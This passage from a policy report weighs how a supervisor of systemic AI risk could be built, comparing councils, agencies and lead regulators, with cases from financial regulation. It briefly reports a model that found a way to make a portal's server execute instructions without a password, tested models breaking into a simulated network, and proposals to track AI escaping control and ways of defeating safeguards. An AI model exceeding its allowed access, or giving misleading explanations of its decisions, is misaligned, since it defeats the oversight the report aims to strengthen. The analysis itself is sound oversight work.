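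Prevention is difficult because someone must know that a dangerous action is possible before they can remove it. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without a password. A supervisor could hardly have banned that method in advance. It could have required a broader limit, such as letting the agent visit only approved websites, but broader limits also block more useful work.

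Prevention and reaction also overlap. Nagaraj and Lee count a compulsory delay, such as an hour's hold on large payments, as prevention because someone has to build it into the system beforehand. But its only purpose is to give people time to react, and someone has to watch the payments during that hour.

The formula also puts a price on the fourth delay, the time it takes to create a new body. Suppose prevention halves the 2% annual rate, but the agency that imposes it needs 18 months to start. The chance of irreversible harm over five years becomes:

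1 − e^(−(0.02 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 3.5)) ≈ 6.3%

That compares with 4.9% if prevention starts at once and 9.5% if it never does. On these invented figures, a slow agency is much better than none, but an existing regulator that could impose the same limits immediately would be better still. Such regulators exist for the banks' agents, but most countries would have to wait the 18 months for one that covers the developers of the models.

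## Where would the expertise come from?

A supervisor needs staff who understand how models behave, how each sector uses them, and how failures pass from one sector to another. In the invented case of the repeating orders, model experts would have to find out that the new version misreads order confirmations. Sector experts would have to know that a hospital without gloves must soon cancel operations, while a shop can wait for stock. The supervisor would also need staff who could foresee that some hospitals would run out even though their own agents worked perfectly, because retailers' agents had emptied the same wholesalers.

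| What the supervisor must know | Council | Committee with a power of direction | Dedicated agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models behave | Little | Little | A good deal, if it can hire testers |
| How each sector uses them | A good deal about its members' sectors | A good deal about finance | Little |
| How failures pass between sectors | Something about finance, little beyond it | Something about finance, little beyond it | Little at first |

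None of the three forms starts with much expertise in how failures pass between sectors. Hiring won't fix this quickly, because hardly anyone has that knowledge yet. Reed and colleagues explain that it is scarce because companies in the AI supply chain tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and some don't realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's, so they may not appear until a customer uses the finished system.

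A supervisor would have to build this knowledge from data, such as records of which services run on which models. The nearest precedent is the Office of Financial Research (OFR), the Treasury office that gathers data for the FSOC.

### The council's staff and its research office

In the 2024 fiscal year the FSOC had the equivalent of 36 full-time employees and a budget of $11 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The OFR had 162 employees and $119 million. Its budget per employee was about $735,000, against $306,000 at the FSOC, presumably because the OFR also spends heavily on market data and the computers to handle it. The OFR can write rules and issue subpoenas only to collect and standardise data. An AI supervisor would need similar power to map who depends on which model.

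Both offices grew under President Obama's Treasury Secretaries, shrank under Steven Mnuchin and grew again under Janet Yellen. The OFR's 2024 budget was about twice its 2019 budget, before adjusting for inflation. Plans as of November 2025 would leave the OFR with fewer employees in fiscal 2026 than at any time since its first years.

These swings happened even though neither office relies on Congress for annual funding. The largest banks pay for both. The Treasury Secretary sets the council's budget, and the OFR's director sets the office's after consulting the Secretary. Congress gave the director a six-year term to provide continuity, but no director has completed one, and as of late 2025 the office had not had a permanent director since 2022. A map of AI dependence would be hard to keep up to date if the people who understood it left whenever the Treasury's leadership changed.

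With so few staff, the council relies on its member agencies, which can lend it people at their own expense. The arrangement is cheap, and the borrowed staff know their industries. But a member can decline to lend anyone to a project it dislikes, and it can lend only the skills its own staff have. The council has an AI working group, but no member agency has publicly shown that it can test a frontier model itself.

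The Treasury may gain some of that skill. President Trump's executive order on AI security put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws and had it co-lead a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the Treasury as relatively new to AI, with little public information about which of its offices will do this work or how much they can take on.

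### What specialist testers can do

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The American equivalent, the US AI Safety Institute, started much smaller, with Congress allowing up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI the following year.

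A recent evaluation shows what the British institute can do. The institute tested whether OpenAI's newest models could break into a simulated, well-protected company network without human help. On December 1, 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access.

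No financial, health or telecommunications regulator has shown that it can run a test like this. Running one takes people who can build the network, get the best performance out of the model and notice when a set-up error has made the task easier. But a supervisor could not learn from the result how many banks run agents on these models, or which payments would stop first if the agents failed.

Test results can also go out of date. Reed and colleagues describe research on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it deals with users and other systems. An agent that passed a test in March may act differently by June, even if the developer hasn't changed the model. The testers would need reports from hospitals, banks and shops to know what to test again.

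As an illustration of how many testers an agency might need, suppose five laboratories each release six models or major updates a year, and each release takes eight people six weeks to test:

5 × 6 × 8 × 6 = 1,440 person-weeks

If each person works 45 weeks a year, the agency needs 32 testers. To repeat the full test in ten different uses, such as hospital purchasing and bank payments, it would need 320, about twice the OFR's staff in 2024. A modest team could therefore keep up with testing the models but not all their uses.

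Falling behind would matter most if the law required testing before release. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If the testers could not keep pace, the government would have to delay models that might be harmless or allow their release without testing.

### How ready are the existing regulators?

The best public evidence comes from Britain, where Parliament has pressed financial regulators on the question. In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that more than three quarters of UK financial firms used AI. It concluded that the "wait-and-see" approach of the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee called for AI stress tests and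 asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who inside a firm is accountable when AI causes harm. The Bank rejected the criticism.

This argument was about how much the regulators had done, so it is only indirect evidence of what their staff know. Their later work suggests they are good at finding out how firms use AI. In their October survey, the Bank and the FCA distinguished agents that support human decisions from those that act with some autonomy. The Bank also uses simulated markets to study how agents might fail together, at least within finance. None of this work required the regulators to check a developer's claims about its model.

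The FCA has enough staff, about 5,000 people, but it designed much of its supervision around individual responsibility. Under its rules for senior managers, a named person answers for each important part of a firm's business, and an inspector can ask that person why something went wrong. In 2026, Sheldon Mills led a review for the FCA of AI's long-term effect on retail finance. The Mills Review acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Reed and colleagues, that when firms delegate work to AI agents, the regulator may be unable to "identify a de facto responsible party".

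Questioning the agent is a poor substitute for questioning the manager. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will offer a plausible explanation of its decision that may have nothing to do with the real cause. An inspector used to interviewing bankers might accept that explanation, whereas a model specialist would rerun the decision many times, changing one detail at a time, to see what altered the outcome.

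The FCA deserves some credit for recognising, in its own review, that nobody may be answerable for an AI agent's decision. But working out why the agent made that decision is harder, and the FCA has yet to show that it can.

### Money and pay in the American bills

A new American agency would have to compete with the AI laboratories for specialists. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) attributes the government's trouble recruiting AI experts partly to slow hiring, uncompetitive pay and the jobs' low prestige. The institute is close to the Trump administration, so the complaint does not come only from people who want more regulation.

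The Great American AI Act draft tried to solve the problem for CAISI. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists an authorisation of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from the private assessors and large developers. Congress would still have had to vote the $100 million, which is ten times what CAISI's predecessor could spend in 2024 but less than the OFR's budget that year. The draft would also have let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the standard federal scale, which stops just short of $200,000 a year.

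The same draft provided for a testing programme with the Energy Department's national laboratories, which would normally have charged for their help. A temporary fellow or consultant could have done AI work for an agency only after both that person and the agency's head certified that the work did not include inherently governmental functions. A visiting academic could probably have tested a model, but probably could not have decided whether to restrict it.

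The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July offered much less, giving the new office only a narrow power to charge fees. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes an Under Secretary who must write three sets of rules in 180 days with no budget and no special pay or hiring powers. The bill did not mention CAISI, so the new office could not count on getting CAISI's staff.

Critics expected the office to be unprepared and underpowered. They are right about the timetable at least, since the federal government takes roughly 100 days to fill an average post, and the Under Secretary would have to write the rules and consult the public on them. The sponsors could reply that Congress often funds new offices through separate spending bills, and that private assessors would do most of the technical work. But the office would have to license those assessors and judge whether their methods were sound,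 and staff who could not test a model themselves would struggle to do that.

Roll Call reported that Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would authorise funding for the center. Unless Congress linked the two bills, that money would go to CAISI, not to the FRONTIER Act's office.

Trahan's November revision addresses part of the criticism by providing for an Office of AI Security rather than only an official to run one. She released a summary on November 19, before the full text was available, according to the press release that Targeted News Service carried. To give the new office what CAISI would have had under the earlier draft, the revised bill would also need to include an authorised budget and an exemption from the federal pay scale.

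### Specialists who are too close and generalists who cannot check

Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or may want to. A government tester who hopes to join one of these companies next year has a reason not to embarrass it. Even a tester who doesn't may have learned from former colleagues which risks to take seriously and which to ignore. The America First Policy Institute's proposed "Tech Force Reserve" could sharpen this conflict, because its members would help the government while continuing their private careers.

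Testers without legal powers also depend on the companies for access. Britain's AI Security Institute examines models before release with the developers' agreement, and a developer that disliked the findings could withdraw its cooperation. A law that guaranteed access would remove that pressure on testers, but it would not change their career prospects.

Leaving the technical work to the company is dangerous too. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully inform the agency about a change that made one of the plane's flight-control systems much more powerful. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The agency had plenty of aviation experts, but it had handed over so much of the checking that they missed the change. A bank or hospital regulator that relied on an AI developer's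 description of its model would start from a weaker position.

A supervisor can catch false claims without knowing as much as the developer. Suppose a developer makes 40 claims about a model's safety, five of them false, and a supervisor tests ten at random. Specialists who recognise every false claim they test have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. Generalists who recognise half of the false claims they test have about a 50% chance, and would have to test 20 claims to nearly match the specialists. A developer that wanted to deceive the supervisor would not scatter its false claims at random, so staff who know where to look become more important.

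Ignorance therefore seems a greater risk than capture when a regulator judges whether a model is safe. If a specialist is too lenient, other experts can repeat the test and expose the error, provided the agency publishes its methods. They have no test to repeat if a generalist accepts a developer's claim without checking it. The balance is different for judgments about how a model is used, because a hospital inspector knows what a missed delivery does to patients and is unlikely to be seeking a job at an AI laboratory.

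Congress could also protect whistleblowers, which could give the supervisor inside knowledge without making it hire insiders. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred AI companies from punishing employees and contractors who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. Employees punished in breach of that rule could have got their jobs back, with double back pay. The July FRONTIER Act instead required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the private assessors were independent of the AI industry. Its summary lists no similar review of the Under Secretary's own staff, who would probably come from the same small group of experts.

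## What causes turf conflicts, and does combining the forms reduce them?

Public bodies sometimes fight over a task that each wants, and sometimes neglect a task because each expects another to do it. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) trace both problems to how Congress assigns authority. They begin with President Obama's joke about salmon, which the Interior Department looks after in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water.

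### Why agencies fight over some tasks and avoid others

Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies, and its members have more to offer voters when those agencies have more to do. For example, when Congress was considering a carbon market in 2009, House Agriculture Committee chair Collin Peterson insisted that the Agriculture Department, not the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), should certify the farm projects that counted towards it.

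Freeman and Rossi also give less self-interested reasons for splitting authority. Lawmakers who want different results may compromise by involving two agencies. Lawmakers may also want the expertise of both, or hope that lobbyists will find two regulators harder to capture than one. Often nobody plans the split, and it builds up as one law follows another.

Once authority is split, it tends to stay split, because legislative committees rarely give up oversight and agencies defend their budgets. After the 2008 crisis, Congress rejected proposals to merge the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with the derivatives regulator. The banking committees oversee the SEC and the agriculture committees oversee the derivatives regulator, so one side would have lost oversight of its agency in a merger.

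Agencies compete for tasks that bring money, staff or credit, and the same incentives lead them to avoid tasks where success is invisible and failure is public. When several agencies share such an unattractive task, each can neglect it and blame the others. Preventing a systemic AI failure is one of these tasks, because nobody notices a disaster that did not happen. Regulators will probably neglect it until the first serious failure, then compete for it when Congress hands out new powers and money.

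### Overlaps and gaps

In the invented case of the repeating orders, a bank regulator and the consumer finance regulator might both claim authority over a bank's payment agent if it was spending customers' money. An overlap like this requires a rule about which regulator leads. Neither regulator would have clear authority over a company that adapted the model and sold it to hospitals, and closing a gap like this usually requires a new law.

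Overlap between regulators can be useful. Freeman and Rossi imagine a Coast Guard inspector who finds a danger on an oil rig that the drilling regulator has missed. Overlap causes problems when two regulators give conflicting orders or each relies on the other to inspect. The Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission addressed one overlap in 1954 by agreeing that only one of them would bring a case against a company over its prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest required otherwise.

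Camacho and Glicksman (2019) warn in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* against treating overlap and coordination as a single question. Two regulators with entirely separate powers may still need to plan together, as a hospital regulator and an AI agency would.

A council brings regulators together but does not remove the turf conflicts between them. Members of the FSOC can ask it for a recommendation when they disagree about which of them should regulate something. According to the Congressional Research Service, none has ever done so, and the members have never publicly shown a disagreement over jurisdiction. They may settle these disputes in private or avoid raising them. Members have not always welcomed the council's involvement. When it considered designating asset managers, the industry and the SEC reportedly stopped the idea at an early stage.

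A new agency adds another party to turf conflicts unless Congress abolishes an old one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined more than forty agencies, by Freeman and Rossi's count, into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over drug investigations continued, and congressional auditors later warned that these disputes could lead to duplicated work and endanger officers. Merging agencies often just moves their conflicts inside the new agency. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, says the choice between combining and dividing decisions never goes away.

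### The money market fund dispute

The best-documented case of a council intervening in a member's area of responsibility is the dispute over money market funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt. The funds sold and bought back their shares at a steady $1, which encouraged investors to treat them like bank accounts. But the fixed price could hide a loss. For example, a fund might have 100 million shares and assets worth $99 million. If the owners of half the shares sell first, at $1 each, they take $50 million. That leaves $49 million for the other half, or 98 cents a share, so every investor has a reason to sell early.

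In September 2008 a large fund that had lent to the failed bank Lehman Brothers could no longer pay $1 a share. Investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them. The SEC tightened its rules for these funds in 2010, but its chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted to go further and proposed that they either let their share price move or hold capital against losses and restrict withdrawals.

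In August 2012 she announced that three of the five commissioners, two Republicans and a Democrat, would not support even publishing the proposal for comment. They wanted more evidence that the 2010 rules had fallen short.

The next month Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner urged the council to use its formal power of recommendation under section 120. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that the council acted at Schapiro's own request, because she could not win a majority at the SEC. Geithner also wanted the council to prepare other steps in case the SEC still refused, including designation, which could have put the funds under the Federal Reserve. On November 13 the council published a draft with three options:

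- Let the share price move with the value of the fund's assets.
- Keep the $1 price, but hold a buffer of up to 1% and delay repayment of a small part of large investors' money.
- Keep the $1 price and hold a buffer of 3%, with other safeguards.

At the end of November the SEC's economists finished a study that the three commissioners had requested. Schapiro left in December, and Mary Jo White became chair in April 2013. The commissioners voted unanimously that June to propose new rules and adopted them by three votes to two on July 23, 2014. The rules required institutional funds that lent to companies or local governments to let their share price move. They also allowed these funds and their retail counterparts to charge fees on withdrawals or suspend them in a crisis. The council never finalized its recommendation.

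Council pressure may have ended the SEC's deadlock, but so may the study. The SEC was stuck in August 2012 and had a proposal within a year, after the council had put forward specific options and Geithner had raised the prospect of another regulator. Two of the three commissioners who had blocked Schapiro voted for the final rules. The study reached them only weeks after the council's draft, so the timing doesn't establish which mattered more.

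On the opposite reading, the council threatened the SEC's independence. Congress gave the SEC five commissioners and limited how many can come from one party, so that no one person could set its policy. Schapiro lost the argument inside the commission, but she held its only seat on the council, which is led by the Treasury Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. The Congressional Research Service points out that the council gives the Secretary a place and a reason to press an agenda on independent regulators. In 2014 some of the other commissioners reportedly complained that they had little access to the council's meetings.

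Both readings are partly true. The council's pressure was real, but the SEC kept the final decision and wrote rules that differed from the council's draft. In March 2020 investors again rushed out of funds that lent to companies, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds. The funds' power to suspend withdrawals seems to have made the rush worse, because investors wanted to leave before a fund used it. That power was not among the council's three options, and the SEC abolished it in 2023. The council helped end a deadlock, but it could not ensure that the resulting rules would work.

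An AI council could press a reluctant health or bank regulator in the same way, but it could not do this in areas that no regulator covers.

### The Senate's dispute over who handles AI

The Senate had its own turf conflict over AI in late 2026, and the result could influence where Congress puts a new supervisor. The conflict goes back at least to 2024, when Chuck Schumer and three other senators ran a working group on AI. Axios (2024) quoted a source who said committee members saw "a little bit of bogarting of territory", and named Commerce, Intelligence, Homeland Security and Judiciary as the most relevant committees. The Banking Committee has since joined them, holding a June 2026 hearing on AI's economic and security effects, according to *Warren ramps up criticism of Trump's AI policy* (2026), from Senator Warren's office.

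Several Democrats have proposed a Senate select committee on AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy, Keith (2026) reported in September in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Senator Gallego has asked for one from the start of the next Congress, according to his office's release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

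The question became urgent when the Democrats won the November midterms, and Chris Van Hollen's challenge to Schumer for majority leader made it part of a leadership contest. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both men to suggest a select committee that would complement the existing committees and have "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set limits on AI quickly.

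Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee instead, which would normally include members of both chambers, and wanted the existing committees to have a stronger role in overseeing the AI industry, as Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). The senators were in effect making much the same choice as the designers of a supervisor, between one new body and stronger existing bodies with a coordinating body above them.

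Committee boundaries matter because the committee that writes a bill usually prefers to give the work to an agency it oversees. Senator Maria Cantwell may chair the Commerce Committee again from January. Her October framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, set standards for frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her committee would keep oversight of that work.

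That fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that the institute already houses CAISI and its testers. Lawmakers also sometimes place programmes in agencies outside their own committees' jurisdiction. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both sit on the Judiciary Committee, yet their 2025 bill put its testing programme in the Energy Department.

Congress would find it harder to assign oversight of a council or a directing committee than of an agency inside one department. If the body included bank, health and telecommunications regulators, several Senate committees could claim jurisdiction, and each might insist on a seat for the agency it oversees. A select committee could settle those claims only if the Senate let it write bills rather than just offer opinions.

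Giving a single committee full control also has a drawback. From 1946 to 1977 a joint committee oversaw American nuclear power, and for most of that time it also wrote the legislation. Responsibility was clear, but the committee became one of the industry's main supporters in Congress.

### Three ways to combine the forms

If an agency had power over frontier developers, including in cases like the repeating orders, Congress could connect it to the sectoral regulators in at least three ways.

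#### A council with the agency as its secretariat

The AI agency would be a voting member of a council of regulators and would also supply its staff. The repeating orders would then go through these steps:

1. The developer and its customers report the fault to the agency, which keeps a record of the important services that run on each model.
2. The agency orders the developer to restore the earlier version, without waiting for a council vote.
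3. The agency's staff send the other members an assessment of which banks, hospitals and shops are in danger.
4. The council recommends that its members make firms suspend their agents, and each member decides whether to do so.

A council inherits its members' powers, so adding the agency would fill the gap in authority over developers but not over hospitals and retailers. A regulator could also still decline a recommendation. The European Central Bank plays a similar role for the European board by providing its secretariat. This gives the board expertise, but it also lets whoever writes the papers influence which risks members discuss. Other regulators might resent an AI agency that decided which problems were theirs to handle.

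The chair could break a tied vote, but this would settle only what the council recommends. After a failure, the agency would answer for the developer and each regulator for its own firms. If everyone had done their own job and the harm had spread between sectors, it would be hard to say who should answer for it.

#### A committee above the regulators and an agency for developers

A committee like the Bank of England's could direct the sectoral regulators on a list of matters, while the AI agency supervised the developers. Before a failure, the committee could direct regulators to cap what an AI agent may spend on duplicate orders. During a failure, it could tell them to make firms suspend their agents while the agency dealt with the model.

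This combination has the most binding authority of the three, but it creates two centres of power. Suppose the faulty update also repaired a serious security flaw. The agency might want to keep the update because withdrawing it would expose every customer to hackers, while the committee might want it withdrawn to stop the orders. The law could prevent a stalemate by letting the committee direct the agency as well and giving the agency's head a seat on the committee. Otherwise the dispute would go to a minister or the president, who would need time to understand it.

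The committee would be the natural body to hold responsible for a systemic failure, because it could have ordered precautions. Its excuse would be that the law did not list the right measure, or that a regulator was slow to carry out a direction. In the United States, this combination would probably be the hardest to pass, since several congressional committees would have to let an outside body give orders to agencies they oversee.

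#### A lead regulator with a duty to consult

Congress could instead make the AI agency the lead whenever a fault began in a model and require it to consult the affected regulators before acting. How much say those regulators had would depend on the wording. Freeman and Rossi arrange the possibilities from the lightest duty to the heaviest:

| Duty | What the deciding agency must do | US example |
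|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Nothing, though it may ask for advice | The EPA, when it registers a pesticide |
| Compulsory consultation | Ask for advice before it acts | Any federal agency whose project might harm a protected species |
| Public response | Publish the advice and its reply | The EPA, when it writes pesticide rules |
| Default position | Follow the advice unless that would conflict with its legal duties, and publish its findings | The energy regulator, when it licenses a hydropower plant |
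| Concurrence | Obtain the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department, when it writes rules on coal mining waste |

A duty can constrain an agency more than its wording suggests. Wildlife agencies only advise other agencies on protected species, but an agency that ignores the advice risks penalties and may lose in court, so the advice can work almost like a veto.

For an AI emergency, a public response seems a sensible minimum. In the case of the repeating orders, the agency could give health regulators an hour to warn it of any danger to patients, then make its decision and publish its reasons later. Requiring their agreement would let one slow regulator keep the faulty model running everywhere.

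Naming a lead agency does not ensure that the others cooperate. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land, and nine agencies signed an agreement the next year. Companies still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the agencies that managed the land, set timetables and required a single shared record. An AI statute could include such terms, because agencies can ignore an agreement that no court will enforce.

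The lead regulator would break any tie and answer for the decision. But it would have no power over the hospitals, so it could fairly deny responsibility for what their agents did. The agencies might also dispute who should lead, since officials may not know for hours whether a fault lies in the model or in how a customer set it up. The law could prevent this dispute by making the AI agency the lead until someone showed the fault lay elsewhere.

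| | Council with the agency as secretariat | Committee plus agency | Lead regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding authority | Over developers; other regulators may decline | Over developers and, on listed matters, regulators | Over developers |
| Speed | Fast for the model, slower for its users | Fast once the law lists the measure | Fast if consultation has a deadline |
| Expertise | Model and sector staff work together | Good, but split between two bodies | Strong on models; borrows the rest |
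| Turf conflicts | Discussed, but may remain unsettled | Settled by the committee if it can direct the agency | Settled by the lead, once everyone accepts who leads |
| Who breaks a tie? | The chair, on recommendations only | The committee, under the same condition | The lead |
| Who answers for a failure? | Each body for its own part | Mainly the committee | The lead, for its orders to the developer |

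### Mehta's clearinghouse

In July 2026 Mehta proposed another arrangement, built around a clearinghouse for reports about advanced AI. Laboratories, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a system was escaping control, security breaches and hidden faults in a model's training. In the American version, the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would assess them.

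The clearinghouse would send each report to one of four working groups, which would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan agreed in advance, with steps such as cutting a system off from the network, and would pass extreme cases to the National Security Council. The groups would include government evaluators, outside experts, and laboratory staff. Laboratory staff would step aside when a report concerned their own employer.

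The clearinghouse would also look for patterns that no laboratory could see alone. If the same way of defeating safeguards worked at two laboratories within a set period, the clearinghouse would treat this as a possible shared weakness. Laboratories whose failure would affect the whole AI sector would be designated "Systemically Important AI Institutions" and face stricter requirements.

These requirements would depend partly on how well outsiders had tested a model, with more safeguards for less thoroughly tested models. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent experts would count as 1,000 if they could examine the model's internals, but as 200 if they could only send it questions.

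The plan should reduce disputes about who responds, because it assigns responsibility for each type of threat before an incident. The export control bureau and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, so its Secretary could settle a dispute between them. The plan could also start fairly quickly because it would begin as a voluntary pilot, but during the pilot nobody would have to report anything or obey the clearinghouse.

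The larger limitation is its coverage. Mehta would start with a pilot for systems that laboratories use internally, which would exclude the purchasing agents in the invented case. The working groups are organized by type of threat, not by industry, and have no places reserved for bank or hospital regulators. The clearinghouse could supply information to any of the three combinations, but it would not replace the part that deals with users.

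Mehta also warns that a government could misuse the clearinghouse to spy on laboratories or punish those it disliked. The proposed protections include strict limits on the use of reports, court review of designations, and automatic expiry of the scheme unless the legislature renews it.

### What combining the forms costs

Each new member of a council has to deal with all the others. A council of ten has 45 pairs of members who might disagree, and an eleventh member raises that to 55. Most pairs will rarely have anything to argue about, but an AI agency would have matters to settle with nearly every other member.

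Whether regulators act one after another or at the same time can matter more than how many there are. Suppose three regulators each need three hours to approve a response to the repeating orders, which waste $60 million an hour. The delay costs $540 million if they work one after another, but $180 million if they work at the same time from the same evidence. If each has a veto, a lobbyist also needs to win over only one of them to block the response.

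Coordination can also save work. Freeman and Rossi describe how the EPA and the highway safety agency wrote joint rules on car emissions and fuel economy after decades of working separately. Their engineers shared data and checked each other's cost estimates, and carmakers got a consistent set of national standards. However, the agencies had months to do this, and both already regulated the same companies.

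Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can blur who in the executive branch is accountable. In the repeating-orders case, the developer's supervisor could say that hospitals should have capped their agents' spending, and the health regulator could say that nobody had told it which model the hospitals used. An investigator independent of both could establish who knew what and who could have acted, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after American plane crashes. But Congress would have to create or choose that investigator, and the other agencies would have one more body to deal with.
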